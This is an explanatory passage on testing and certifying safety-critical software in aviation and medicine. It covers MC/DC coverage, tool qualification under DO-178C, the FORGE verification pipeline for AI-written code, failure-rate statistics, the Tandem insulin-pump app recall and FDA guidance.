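Suppose a drone should swerve if it has a valid track of another aircraft (A) and that aircraft is either close (B) or approaching fast (C). The whole expression, "A and (B or C)", is a decision, and A, B and C are its conditions. MC/DC requires tests in which the decision comes out both ways, each condition takes both values, and each condition changes the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

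| Test | A: valid track | B: close | C: approaching fast | Swerve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes in each pair, so each condition can affect it on its own. Trying every combination would take eight tests. A decision with n independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as n + 1 tests, so 20 conditions can take as few as 21 tests instead of 1,048,576.

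Now suppose the programmer forgot C and wrote "A and B". That decision has only two conditions, and tests 1, 2 and 3 give it full MC/DC. All three pass, because C is false in each. Test 4 would expose the omission, but full coverage of the faulty code doesn't require it, so a tester would think of it only by reading the requirement.

Random tests can reach full coverage with even less thought. If each of three conditions were true half the time, 40 random tests would include all eight combinations about 96% of the time. But coverage only measures whether code ran, and a random test without an expected result cannot show that the code ran correctly.

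For example, suppose a drone must detect other aircraft up to 20 nautical miles (37 km) away, but its code compares the distance with 20 km. Random test distances from 0 to 100 km soon produce both outcomes of that comparison, so coverage is complete and the program doesn't crash. In flight, the drone would detect an aircraft closing at 900 km/h when it was 80 seconds away, instead of 148.

A property-based test that checked whether the drone detects every aircraft within 37 km would catch this fault quickly. Such a test could plausibly count towards DO-178C compliance, since the property it checks restates a requirement. The team would have to keep the generated inputs so that others could repeat the test.

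### Qualifying the tool that writes the code

DO-178C lets a team skip a required check if a tool makes the check unnecessary or does it automatically. The team must then qualify the tool by producing evidence that it can be trusted for that job. The rules for qualification are in DO-330, a companion document to DO-178C. They are strictest for a tool that writes flight code, because it can introduce an error. For Level A software, qualifying a code generator takes roughly as much rigour as developing the flight software itself. A tool that only measures coverage needs less evidence, since the worst it can do is miss an error.

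Code from an unqualified generator needs the same reviews and tests as handwritten code. Similarly, if an AI writes the tests, either somebody reviews them or the AI needs qualification as a checking tool.

A language model would be hard to qualify because its output varies, which is also the problem under the car standard ISO 26262. *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a slide deck from ELISA, a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, also raises the questions of how the AI was trained and whether anyone can estimate how often it errs. It concludes that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes. Varying output is less of an obstacle to checking the generated code, which is an ordinary file that stays the same once the model has written it.

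Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for checksum routines that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and each broke the rules between 13 and 67 times. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now old, and ChatGPT corrected a violation when Umer pointed it out. An automatic checker found all the violations, so a current agent that could run the checker would probably remove most of them without help. Checking whether the code meets its requirements is much harder to automate.

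### What the regulators have said

Neither the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) appears to have issued specific rules for AI-written flight code in 2025 or 2026. The closest statement is in a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, which proposes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". Under the proposal, people who rely on the output without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

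The paper doesn't mention code, but this is much the same as the existing rule when applied to code. A team that let one model write both the program and its tests would have trouble claiming that the tests were independent.

Most of EASA's work on AI concerns systems that learn from data, such as an assistant for pilots. Its first regulatory proposal, from November 2025, covers machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of further guidance, but the announcement does not mention AI-written code. The draft may cover code-writing tools, because ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists the draft under AI-based tooling. According to the same slides, an aviation standard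 for AI, ED-324/ARP6983, is expected by the end of 2026.

The FAA has said less. The principles in FAA (2024) include treating AI as an engineering tool and using existing regulation as much as possible. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency expected to issue a policy statement late that year telling applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in developing documents. It is unclear whether the statement appeared. The FAA notice *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (March 2025) covers only the agency's own employees and contractors. In its blog post *BWB and AI* (2026), the consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing AI-based aircraft design. It expects the agency to hold AI output to the existing safety requirements.

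Manufacturers already use AI to write software. Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025) describes an engineer who works with Code Assistant, one of the company's more than 70 generative AI applications. This example doesn't show that AI has written any of Boeing's flight software.

### A collision avoidance system for drones

The best public example of generated code under DO-178C used a conventional code generator, not AI. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Level B case study based on NASA requirements. The system detects and tracks other aircraft, decides which are a threat, and commands the drone to avoid them. Most of its C code came from Embedded Coder, which translates diagrams by fixed rules. People wrote the code that joined the parts, and the tests also came from conventional methods. The software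 was not yet fully integrated, so no lives depended on it.

The tests ran the program on simulated positions and sensor readings, with and without other traffic. They covered 62% of the statements and 39% of the branches in the file that chooses the avoidance manoeuvre. Level B requires full coverage of both, or a justification for every gap.

The gaps exposed support functions that Embedded Coder had added and no test had run. One was `rtIsNaNF`, which checks for NaN ("not a number"), the result of calculations such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether NaN is less than a limit always gives false. So if a faulty sensor led to a distance of NaN, a simple check for nearby aircraft would find nothing close.

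The untested code might therefore matter most when a sensor fails. But it might never run, because the system is also required to check sensor data before using it, and that check may already reject NaN. Coverage analysis reveals the untested code, but someone who understands the design has to determine whether it can run. A property-based test would probably have led to this question sooner, since Hypothesis includes NaN by default when it generates floating-point numbers.

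Zrelli and colleagues expected more specialised tests to raise the coverage but did not report a new figure. They later ran 44 tests based on the requirements, and all passed. A model checker also found no violations in the C code for sensor inputs within the range they set.

The more dangerous faults were found before there was any code. The requirements did not state clearly when the drone should begin a manoeuvre, or which of several threats it should deal with first. The researchers had written the requirements in Alloy, a language whose analyser searches small models for counterexamples. The analyser found a case in which the system identified a threat and did nothing. Code coverage could not have revealed this fault, because tests could run every branch of a program that followed the incomplete requirements.

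The project also shows why somebody has to examine the evidence itself. The management software marked every coding objective as 100% fulfilled, including those for complete and correct integration output and correct parameter files. Yet Zrelli and colleagues write that integration is incomplete and that they have not yet generated the parameter data.

### FORGE, a pipeline for AI-written code

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE to produce evidence that could one day support the certification of AI-written code. It has seven steps:

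1. The developers turn a description of the system into numbered requirements.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a Java program in stages, from the overall structure down to the details, and links each part to a requirement. Automatic checks confirm that the program compiles, that every requirement has some code, and that the code avoids constructs the later steps can't handle.
3. A parser turns the Java into a structured model.
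4. Another program extracts a state machine, which consists of the controller's modes and the conditions for moving between them.
5. Templates turn the two models into three mathematical descriptions.
6. Three verifiers check the descriptions. Dafny checks individual transitions, FDR4 checks that the whole machine cannot get stuck or loop internally for ever, and Isabelle checks that every mode has a way to continue and that certain conditions always hold. An audit then rejects any proof that passed only because it had nothing to prove.
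7. Each failure becomes an instruction to Claude, which revises the Java.

Wei and colleagues tried FORGE on three controllers: one for a ground robot, one for a robot that searches for chemical leaks, and one that keeps an underwater vehicle from colliding with things. The programs were 221 to 618 lines long, and no lives depended on them. To find out which feedback mattered, the researchers also ran the process with some of it removed:

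| Feedback to the model | Runs | Runs that passed every verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 30 | 0 |
| Compilation and extraction errors | 15 | 0 |
| The same, plus the verifiers' results | 15 | 15 |

With full feedback, all 15 runs succeeded within two or three rounds. Each run took at most 15 minutes of computer time, not counting the time Claude took to write the code. These results are good evidence that the verifiers' feedback helps, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

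The zeros in the table don't mean that all 45 programs were dangerous. Every first attempt at the ground robot used the name "clock", which clashed with a reserved word in the verifiers' languages. In another case, Isabelle rejected the chemical robot's final mode because nothing happened in it, although the Java code behaved harmlessly.

A pass also does not by itself show that the code meets its requirements, because FORGE derives the descriptions it verifies from the Java. If the underwater vehicle were required to turn away from obstacles at 50 m and Claude wrote 5 m, the extracted description would also contain 5 m, and all three verifiers could pass it. The link between requirement and code would not catch the error either, since Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it detects missing implementations but not incorrect ones. A single test based on the requirement would expose the fault.

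Wei and colleagues list much that certification still requires: evidence about the development process, tool qualification, validation of the requirements, independent checks, configuration management and review of the whole safety argument. They also have not yet shown that the extracted models mean the same as the Java code. FORGE verifies those models but does not test the compiled program on the computer that would run it. DO-178C has a supplement that lets proofs replace some tests, but it still requires testing on the real hardware or something close to it.

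AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, advertises a product that combines AI with proof in SPARK, a language for critical software. SPARK lets programmers state what a routine must do separately from the code. This separation would avoid FORGE's weakness if a person wrote or reviewed those statements, but not if the same model wrote both them and the code. The company's slogan that the product "proves every line" doesn't specify who decides what to prove.

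### Three billion hours without a failure

Regulators expect catastrophic failures of a large airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−λT)

Setting this to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives T ≈ 3/λ, which is the earlier 3/N bound with hours in place of tests. For λ = 10⁻⁹, the test has to run for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would need 34 years. If one of them failed, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, and repairing the fault would produce a new program, so the hours would have to be counted again from zero.

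For failures one grade less severe, which correspond to Level B, the usual limit for large aircraft is one failure in ten million hours. Demonstrating even that would take 30 million hours of testing, or about 3,400 years.

Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing cannot measure reliability at the level that life-critical software needs. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run for t hours without a failure. If the observer starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program survives another s hours is

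t / (t + s)

After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t failure-free hours is therefore one half. After a failure-free year of testing, the chance of a billion more failure-free hours is about one in 114,000. An observer can justify a higher estimate only by having more confidence in the program before testing, for example because of how the developers worked or how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini argued that such evidence is also far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

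DO-178C avoids the problem by not assigning a failure rate to software. It requires more work when a program is more critical, and regulators judge from experience that the work is enough. That experience comes mostly from code written by people or conventional code generators. Language models may make different mistakes, so the experience may not apply to their code even if that code meets the same objectives.

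### Whether simulation can supply the hours

Simulated flights can run much faster than real ones. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulation at 1,000 times real time, they would complete 3 billion flight hours in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. They could also repeat the whole test after every change to the code, which no real fleet could do.

Some systems do not need even that much. Suppose a drone gets onto a collision course with another aircraft once in 10,000 flight hours, and its avoidance software can cause harm only then. To keep harmful failures below one in a billion hours, the software must fail in fewer than one in 100,000 of these encounters. Showing this takes 300,000 simulated encounters without a failure, which one computer could finish in three and a half days at one encounter a second.

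The calculation is sound, but its assumptions are hard to verify. The software might also command a dangerous manoeuvre when no other aircraft is near, and the simulated encounters have to be as varied as real ones. More generally, let rᵢ be how often situation i occurs per flight hour and qᵢ the probability that the software fails in it. The overall failure rate is

λ = Σ rᵢqᵢ

Simulation can measure qᵢ for the situations that its designers included. If they left out a situation that occurs once in ten million hours, and the software always fails in it, that situation alone makes the failure rate 100 times too high. More simulated hours would not reveal it, just as more seeds would not have helped TigerBeetle's fuzzers find the missing transfers. It would take 3 billion hours of real flight to show by observation alone that the omitted situations together occur less than once in a billion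 hours. The simulator also needs an oracle that recognises every dangerous outcome.

Simulator tests can miss the conditions that lead to an accident, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down automatically, and did so before two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had used a flight simulator to test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that those tests had not simulated the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS in both accidents, or the cockpit alarms that the reading set off.

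## Healthcare: an insulin pump recall and the FDA's testing guidance

In healthcare, as in the cockpit of the 737 MAX, a fault can spread from one device to another. In 2024, repeated crashes of an iPhone app drained the batteries of insulin pumps that its users depended on to stay alive. Neither the regulator nor the manufacturer has published anything linking the fault to AI-written code, and their notices don't explain how the company tested the app.

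### How an app crash stopped insulin

Tandem Diabetes Care makes the t:slim X2, a pump that delivers insulin under the skin. The company's t:connect app displays the pump's data on a phone, and some users can also request a dose through it. Tandem released version 2.7 for iPhones on 12 February 2024. In *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes what could happen next:

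1. The app crashed, and the phone's operating system relaunched it automatically.
2. This cycle repeated from time to time, and each repetition added Bluetooth traffic between phone and pump.
3. The traffic drained the pump's battery, so the pump could shut down earlier than its user expected.
4. Without insulin, the user's blood sugar rose, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

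By 15 April the FDA had counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app and was Class I, the most serious kind, although users only had to update the app. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospitalisations. Its figure is probably lower because it counted only confirmed high blood sugar and events that required medical treatment.

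Tandem acknowledged in August that some customers' batteries were still draining too fast after the first repair, version 2.7.1, and it released version 2.8.2 on 20 August. In October it told users to delete and reinstall the app, according to the FDA's database entry, *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024). That entry lists the cause as "Software Design Change". None of the notices explains why the app crashed.

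### What each method might have caught

A fuzzer might have found the crash if its harness could produce whatever triggered it. But a developer could reasonably have given a phone app crash a low priority, because the pump can work without the phone. A fuzzer also restarts the program after a crash and continues with the next input, so it would not have reported the relaunch, which caused the damage, as a fault.

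The harm appears only in a property of the whole system, such as "no app behaviour may cut the pump's battery life below 48 hours". Suppose a battery normally lasts L₀ hours, the app relaunches r times an hour, and each relaunch uses as much power as m minutes of normal running. The battery then lasts

L = L₀ / (1 + rm/60)

With invented values of 120 hours for L₀ and 10 minutes for m, six relaunches an hour cut battery life to 60 hours, and 30 cut it to 20. A user who charges the pump every two days runs out of power once the app relaunches more than nine times an hour. In outline, the test is:

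```
@given(lists(app_events()))
def test_battery(events):
    pump = full_pump()
    simulate(pump, phone_app, events, hours=48)
    assert pump.is_running()
```

The generator should include crashes and relaunches among its events, along with lost signals and phone restarts. The test can then catch the battery drain even if nobody knows what makes the real app crash. It would have been a better check on version 2.7.1 than a replay of the original crash, because it fails whatever causes the drain. However, it needs simulated time, as in TigerBeetle's simulator, and a battery model based on measurements of a real pump.

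The advice to reinstall the app suggests that something left over from an earlier version still affected it, although Tandem's notices don't say so. If so, a test that always began with a fresh installation would have missed the problem. TigerBeetle's fuzzers had the same gap when they didn't test upgrades.

Researchers have built simulators that cover more of such a system. Zhou and Ren (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, connected insulin-dosing programs to simulated patients and injected faults modelled on real recalls and adverse events reported to the FDA. They measured success by the patient's blood sugar. One controller, OpenAPS, kept it in the safe range 93.49% of the time on average, and the other 79.46%. By this measure, a pump that stops is a failure whatever the cause, but a fault like Tandem's can occur in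 the simulation only if it includes the phone and the battery.

A trace of radio use would have shown the cause of the drain. Here is an invented one, with the same figures as above:

```
02:14:07  app starts and connects to pump       battery 61%
02:16:01  app crashes
02:16:03  app restarts and connects to pump     battery 61%
...
03:14:03  app connects for the 32nd time        battery 56%
```

The pump used 5% of its battery in an hour, when it would normally use less than 1%. A log of insulin doses alone would have looked normal until the pump stopped. Logging also uses power, which can change the battery drain being recorded, so the engineers would have to keep the log entries short.

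Traces could also have come from phones in everyday use, where the fault occurred. The app can upload pump data to Tandem's servers. If those data include the battery level, comparing levels from before and after the update might have revealed the drain before anyone was hurt.

Waiting for injuries is a much slower way to detect such a fault. If every report came from a different user, about one user in 383 reported an injury within roughly two months. A trial with 200 users would have had a 41% chance of recording at least one injury, and a 95% chance would have required about 1,150 users. Drained batteries were presumably more common than injuries, so a trial that measured battery life could have been smaller.

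Another Tandem recall, in July 2025, involved an app that, according to the FDA record, had trouble pairing with the pump and displayed graphics incorrectly when the phone's language ran from right to left. Android users with phones set to Hebrew could see a blank screen. The FDA warned that this could lead to wrong treatment decisions. A generator that chose the phone's language at random would soon have included Hebrew. Because a blank screen is not a crash, the test would also have needed to check a property such as "every reading visible in English is visible in every other language".

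### What the FDA recommends and what the law requires

The FDA recommends fuzz testing in its guidance on security, which is more about attackers than accidents like Tandem's. In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, it asks manufacturers to consider including several kinds of security testing when they apply to sell a device. One category, "malformed and unexpected inputs", covers robustness and fuzz testing. The list also includes code analysis, searches for known vulnerabilities and attempts to combine several weaknesses into one attack. The FDA separately recommends penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the device.

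The section on testing sets no minimum number of inputs or hours for a fuzzer, but the FDA asks who performed the tests and how independent the testers were of the developers. It also recommends repeating security tests after release, for example once a year.

A security tester might have found Tandem's problem by asking whether an attacker could drain the battery with repeated connections. One of the recommended tests, which covers how security controls perform under maximum traffic, comes close to this. The FDA also points out that developers may leave an ordinary bug alone if it is unlikely to matter, but may need to fix one that an attacker can trigger at will, even if it would rarely occur by accident.

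None of this is binding. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), an article by lawyers in Bloomberg Government, likewise notes that the guidance mandates no specific technical measures.

The law itself imposes broader duties. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts Bluetooth as an ability to connect, so a new pump like Tandem's would probably qualify. Anyone who applies to sell such a device must provide:

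- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release
- processes that give "reasonable assurance" of cybersecurity, including updates and patches
- a list of the device's software components

A separate quality regulation, whose current version took effect on 2 February 2026, incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. It requires manufacturers to have procedures for verifying that a design meets its requirements and for validating the design. These duties apply to safety as well as security, and would cover a battery-life requirement if one existed.

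### How IEC 62304 grades medical software

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing medical device software. It grades a program by the worst harm that a failure could cause after taking account of safeguards outside the software. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, summarises the three classes:

| Class | Possible harm | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|---|
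| A | No injury | Requirements, system tests and release |
| B | Injury, but not serious | The same, plus the architecture and tests of the parts separately and together |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same, plus the detailed design |

To choose a class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail. The manufacturer must treat unclassified software as Class C. A system has the highest class of any of its components.

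A safeguard outside the software can lower the class. For example, a motor that physically cannot run too fast protects the patient if the program sets too high a speed. A second program can be such a safeguard if it runs on its own hardware, but not if it belongs to the same software system. For a fault like Tandem's, the pump could limit how often any phone may connect to it, which would protect it from crashes nobody had foreseen.

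*Implementing IEC 62304 for Safe and Effective Medical Device Software, PART 2*, from the testing-tool vendor LDRA, describes the testing in more detail. Tests of individual units should cover, among other things, the order of events, the handling of faults and every boundary condition. When engineers combine the units, they can also test invalid inputs, unexpected sequences and missed deadlines. Generated tests suit much of this work. But IEC 62304 also requires manufacturers to evaluate whether their test procedures are correct, so they can't accept AI-written tests just because those tests pass.

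The standard dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft replaces the three classes with two levels and combines B and C into the higher one. In July 2026 the Johner Institute wrote that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments and might not publish the new edition until 2029.

### Whether AI-written device code can be cleared

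The FDA does not appear to have issued a statement on using AI coding tools to write medical device software. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, open for comment until 19 October 2026, concerns devices that contain generative AI. It is a discussion paper, not draft guidance. According to the FDA's announcement (2026), the paper also discusses AI agents, but again as part of the devices.

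Consultants disagree about whether medical devices with AI-written code can get FDA clearance. Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) reports that many regulatory advisers think they can't, but argues that compliance depends on the evidence supporting the code, whoever wrote it. Innolitics sells help with getting clearance and guarantees it for some products, so it has a strong financial interest in this view.

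Its advice is to "wrap, don't rewrite". In a hypothetical example, heart specialists have used a language model to write a program that looks for early signs of heart failure. The consultants write down what the program must do, analyse the possible hazards, and build a wrapper that checks the program's inputs and outputs and handles its crashes. They then replace insecure components and link every requirement to a test. Innolitics warns that generated code "is not done when it passes tests", because somebody must also review each change and sign it off.

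Innolitics supports its case with earlier changes that the FDA accepted, such as software without a graphical interface and development in short cycles. Those precedents show that the agency is flexible about methods, but they are weaker evidence about unread code, because people could still read and explain the earlier programs.

A wrapper also protects only against failures its authors anticipated. A check that an infusion rate lies between 0.1 and 100 mL/h would have accepted both 2 and 10 mL/h, the wrong rates in the infusion example. Recovering from crashes isn't always safe either, as the relaunches of Tandem's app showed.

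### Generated tests for a cancer registry

The Cancer Registry of Norway collects data on cancer patients from hospitals and laboratories, and researchers and policymakers rely on its statistics. A program called GURI checks the incoming messages against medical rules. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (Laaber, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to replace some of the registry's manual testing with generated tests. People wrote GURI and its rules, and EvoMaster, a conventional search tool, generated the tests without a language model. The experiments ran on a separate copy of GURI, so they did not affect any patient's record.

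The newest version had 70 rules for validating messages and 43 for combining them into cases. One validation rule is:

message type = H ⇒ (surgery = 96 ⇒ basis > 32)

Under one rule, a message of type H that gives the surgery code as 96 must have a "basis" code above 32. GURI reports whether each rule passed, failed, produced a warning or did not apply.

Ordinary code coverage is a poor guide here because GURI stores its rules in a database. Medical staff have kept changing those rules over the years, while the source code has hardly changed. The researchers therefore built EvoGURI, a version of the tool that keeps any test that makes a rule give a result no earlier test had produced. A coverage-guided fuzzer works the same way, except that it keeps tests that reach new branches in the code.

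Both results matter, because a passing test may not expose a mistake in the rule. A message of type H with surgery code 50 passes the rule above only because the rule doesn't apply to it, and it would still pass if someone changed "> 32" to "≤ 32". A test that makes the rule fail must use surgery code 96 and a low basis code such as 20, and that test does expose the change.

The researchers ran each of five versions of the tool 30 times, for an hour each time, on ten historical sets of rules. On average, EvoGURI made 31 of the 54 validation rules pass at least once and 38 fail at least once, and it made every combining rule pass. The tools did better after the researchers supplied the values each medical field allows, since they then wasted fewer attempts on invalid messages. Simple random generation did at least as well as the searches guided by code coverage.

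The tests also found a few real errors, mostly crashes on malformed dates. For a stronger check, Laaber and colleagues planted 2,279 small faults in the rules, one at a time. The tests from EvoGURI and two other versions caught 96% to 100% of them.

That score is high partly because the tests, like EvoSuite's, treat the program's current answers as correct. They detect later changes to a rule, but not a wrong number that a doctor entered in the original version.

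Two other medical projects used different oracles. *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System* describes Tucuxi, which helps doctors adjust drug doses. Its developers wrote a fuzzer that takes a valid file about an invented patient and damages it, for example by making a date invalid or removing a unit of measurement. The fuzzer found errors in how Tucuxi read damaged files, which the developers fixed. Missing units are worth testing because a program that reads grams as milligrams may run without an error and give a dose a thousand times too low. The developers checked doses separately, with hand-made cases for the cancer drug imatinib.

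*Analytical validation of Exandra* describes software that recommends treatment for type 2 diabetes. Its developers generated random patients, then asked medical experts, including some appointed by Diabetes Canada, to judge the recommendations. Doctors can recognise bad advice that simple property tests would miss, but they can review far fewer cases than a computer can generate.

### The missing evidence on patient harm

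No published study appears to show that fuzzers, property tests or traces have reduced harm to patients. The studies above measured crashes, planted faults, expert verdicts or simulated blood sugar. Fewer software faults should mean fewer injuries, but the size of the effect is unknown, and testing effort spent on harmless crashes may not reduce injuries at all.

Measuring the effect would take a lot of data. Suppose 2% of medical programs led to an injury recall each year, and generated tests halved that to 1%. By the usual statistical standards, a one-year comparison would need about this many programs in each group:

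n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Innolitics counts only 2,589 standalone medical programs that the FDA cleared between 2016 and April 2026. Comparing recall rates would require fewer programs if each were followed for several years. But companies that fuzz their software are probably more careful in other ways, so a lower recall rate among them would not prove that fuzzing was the cause.
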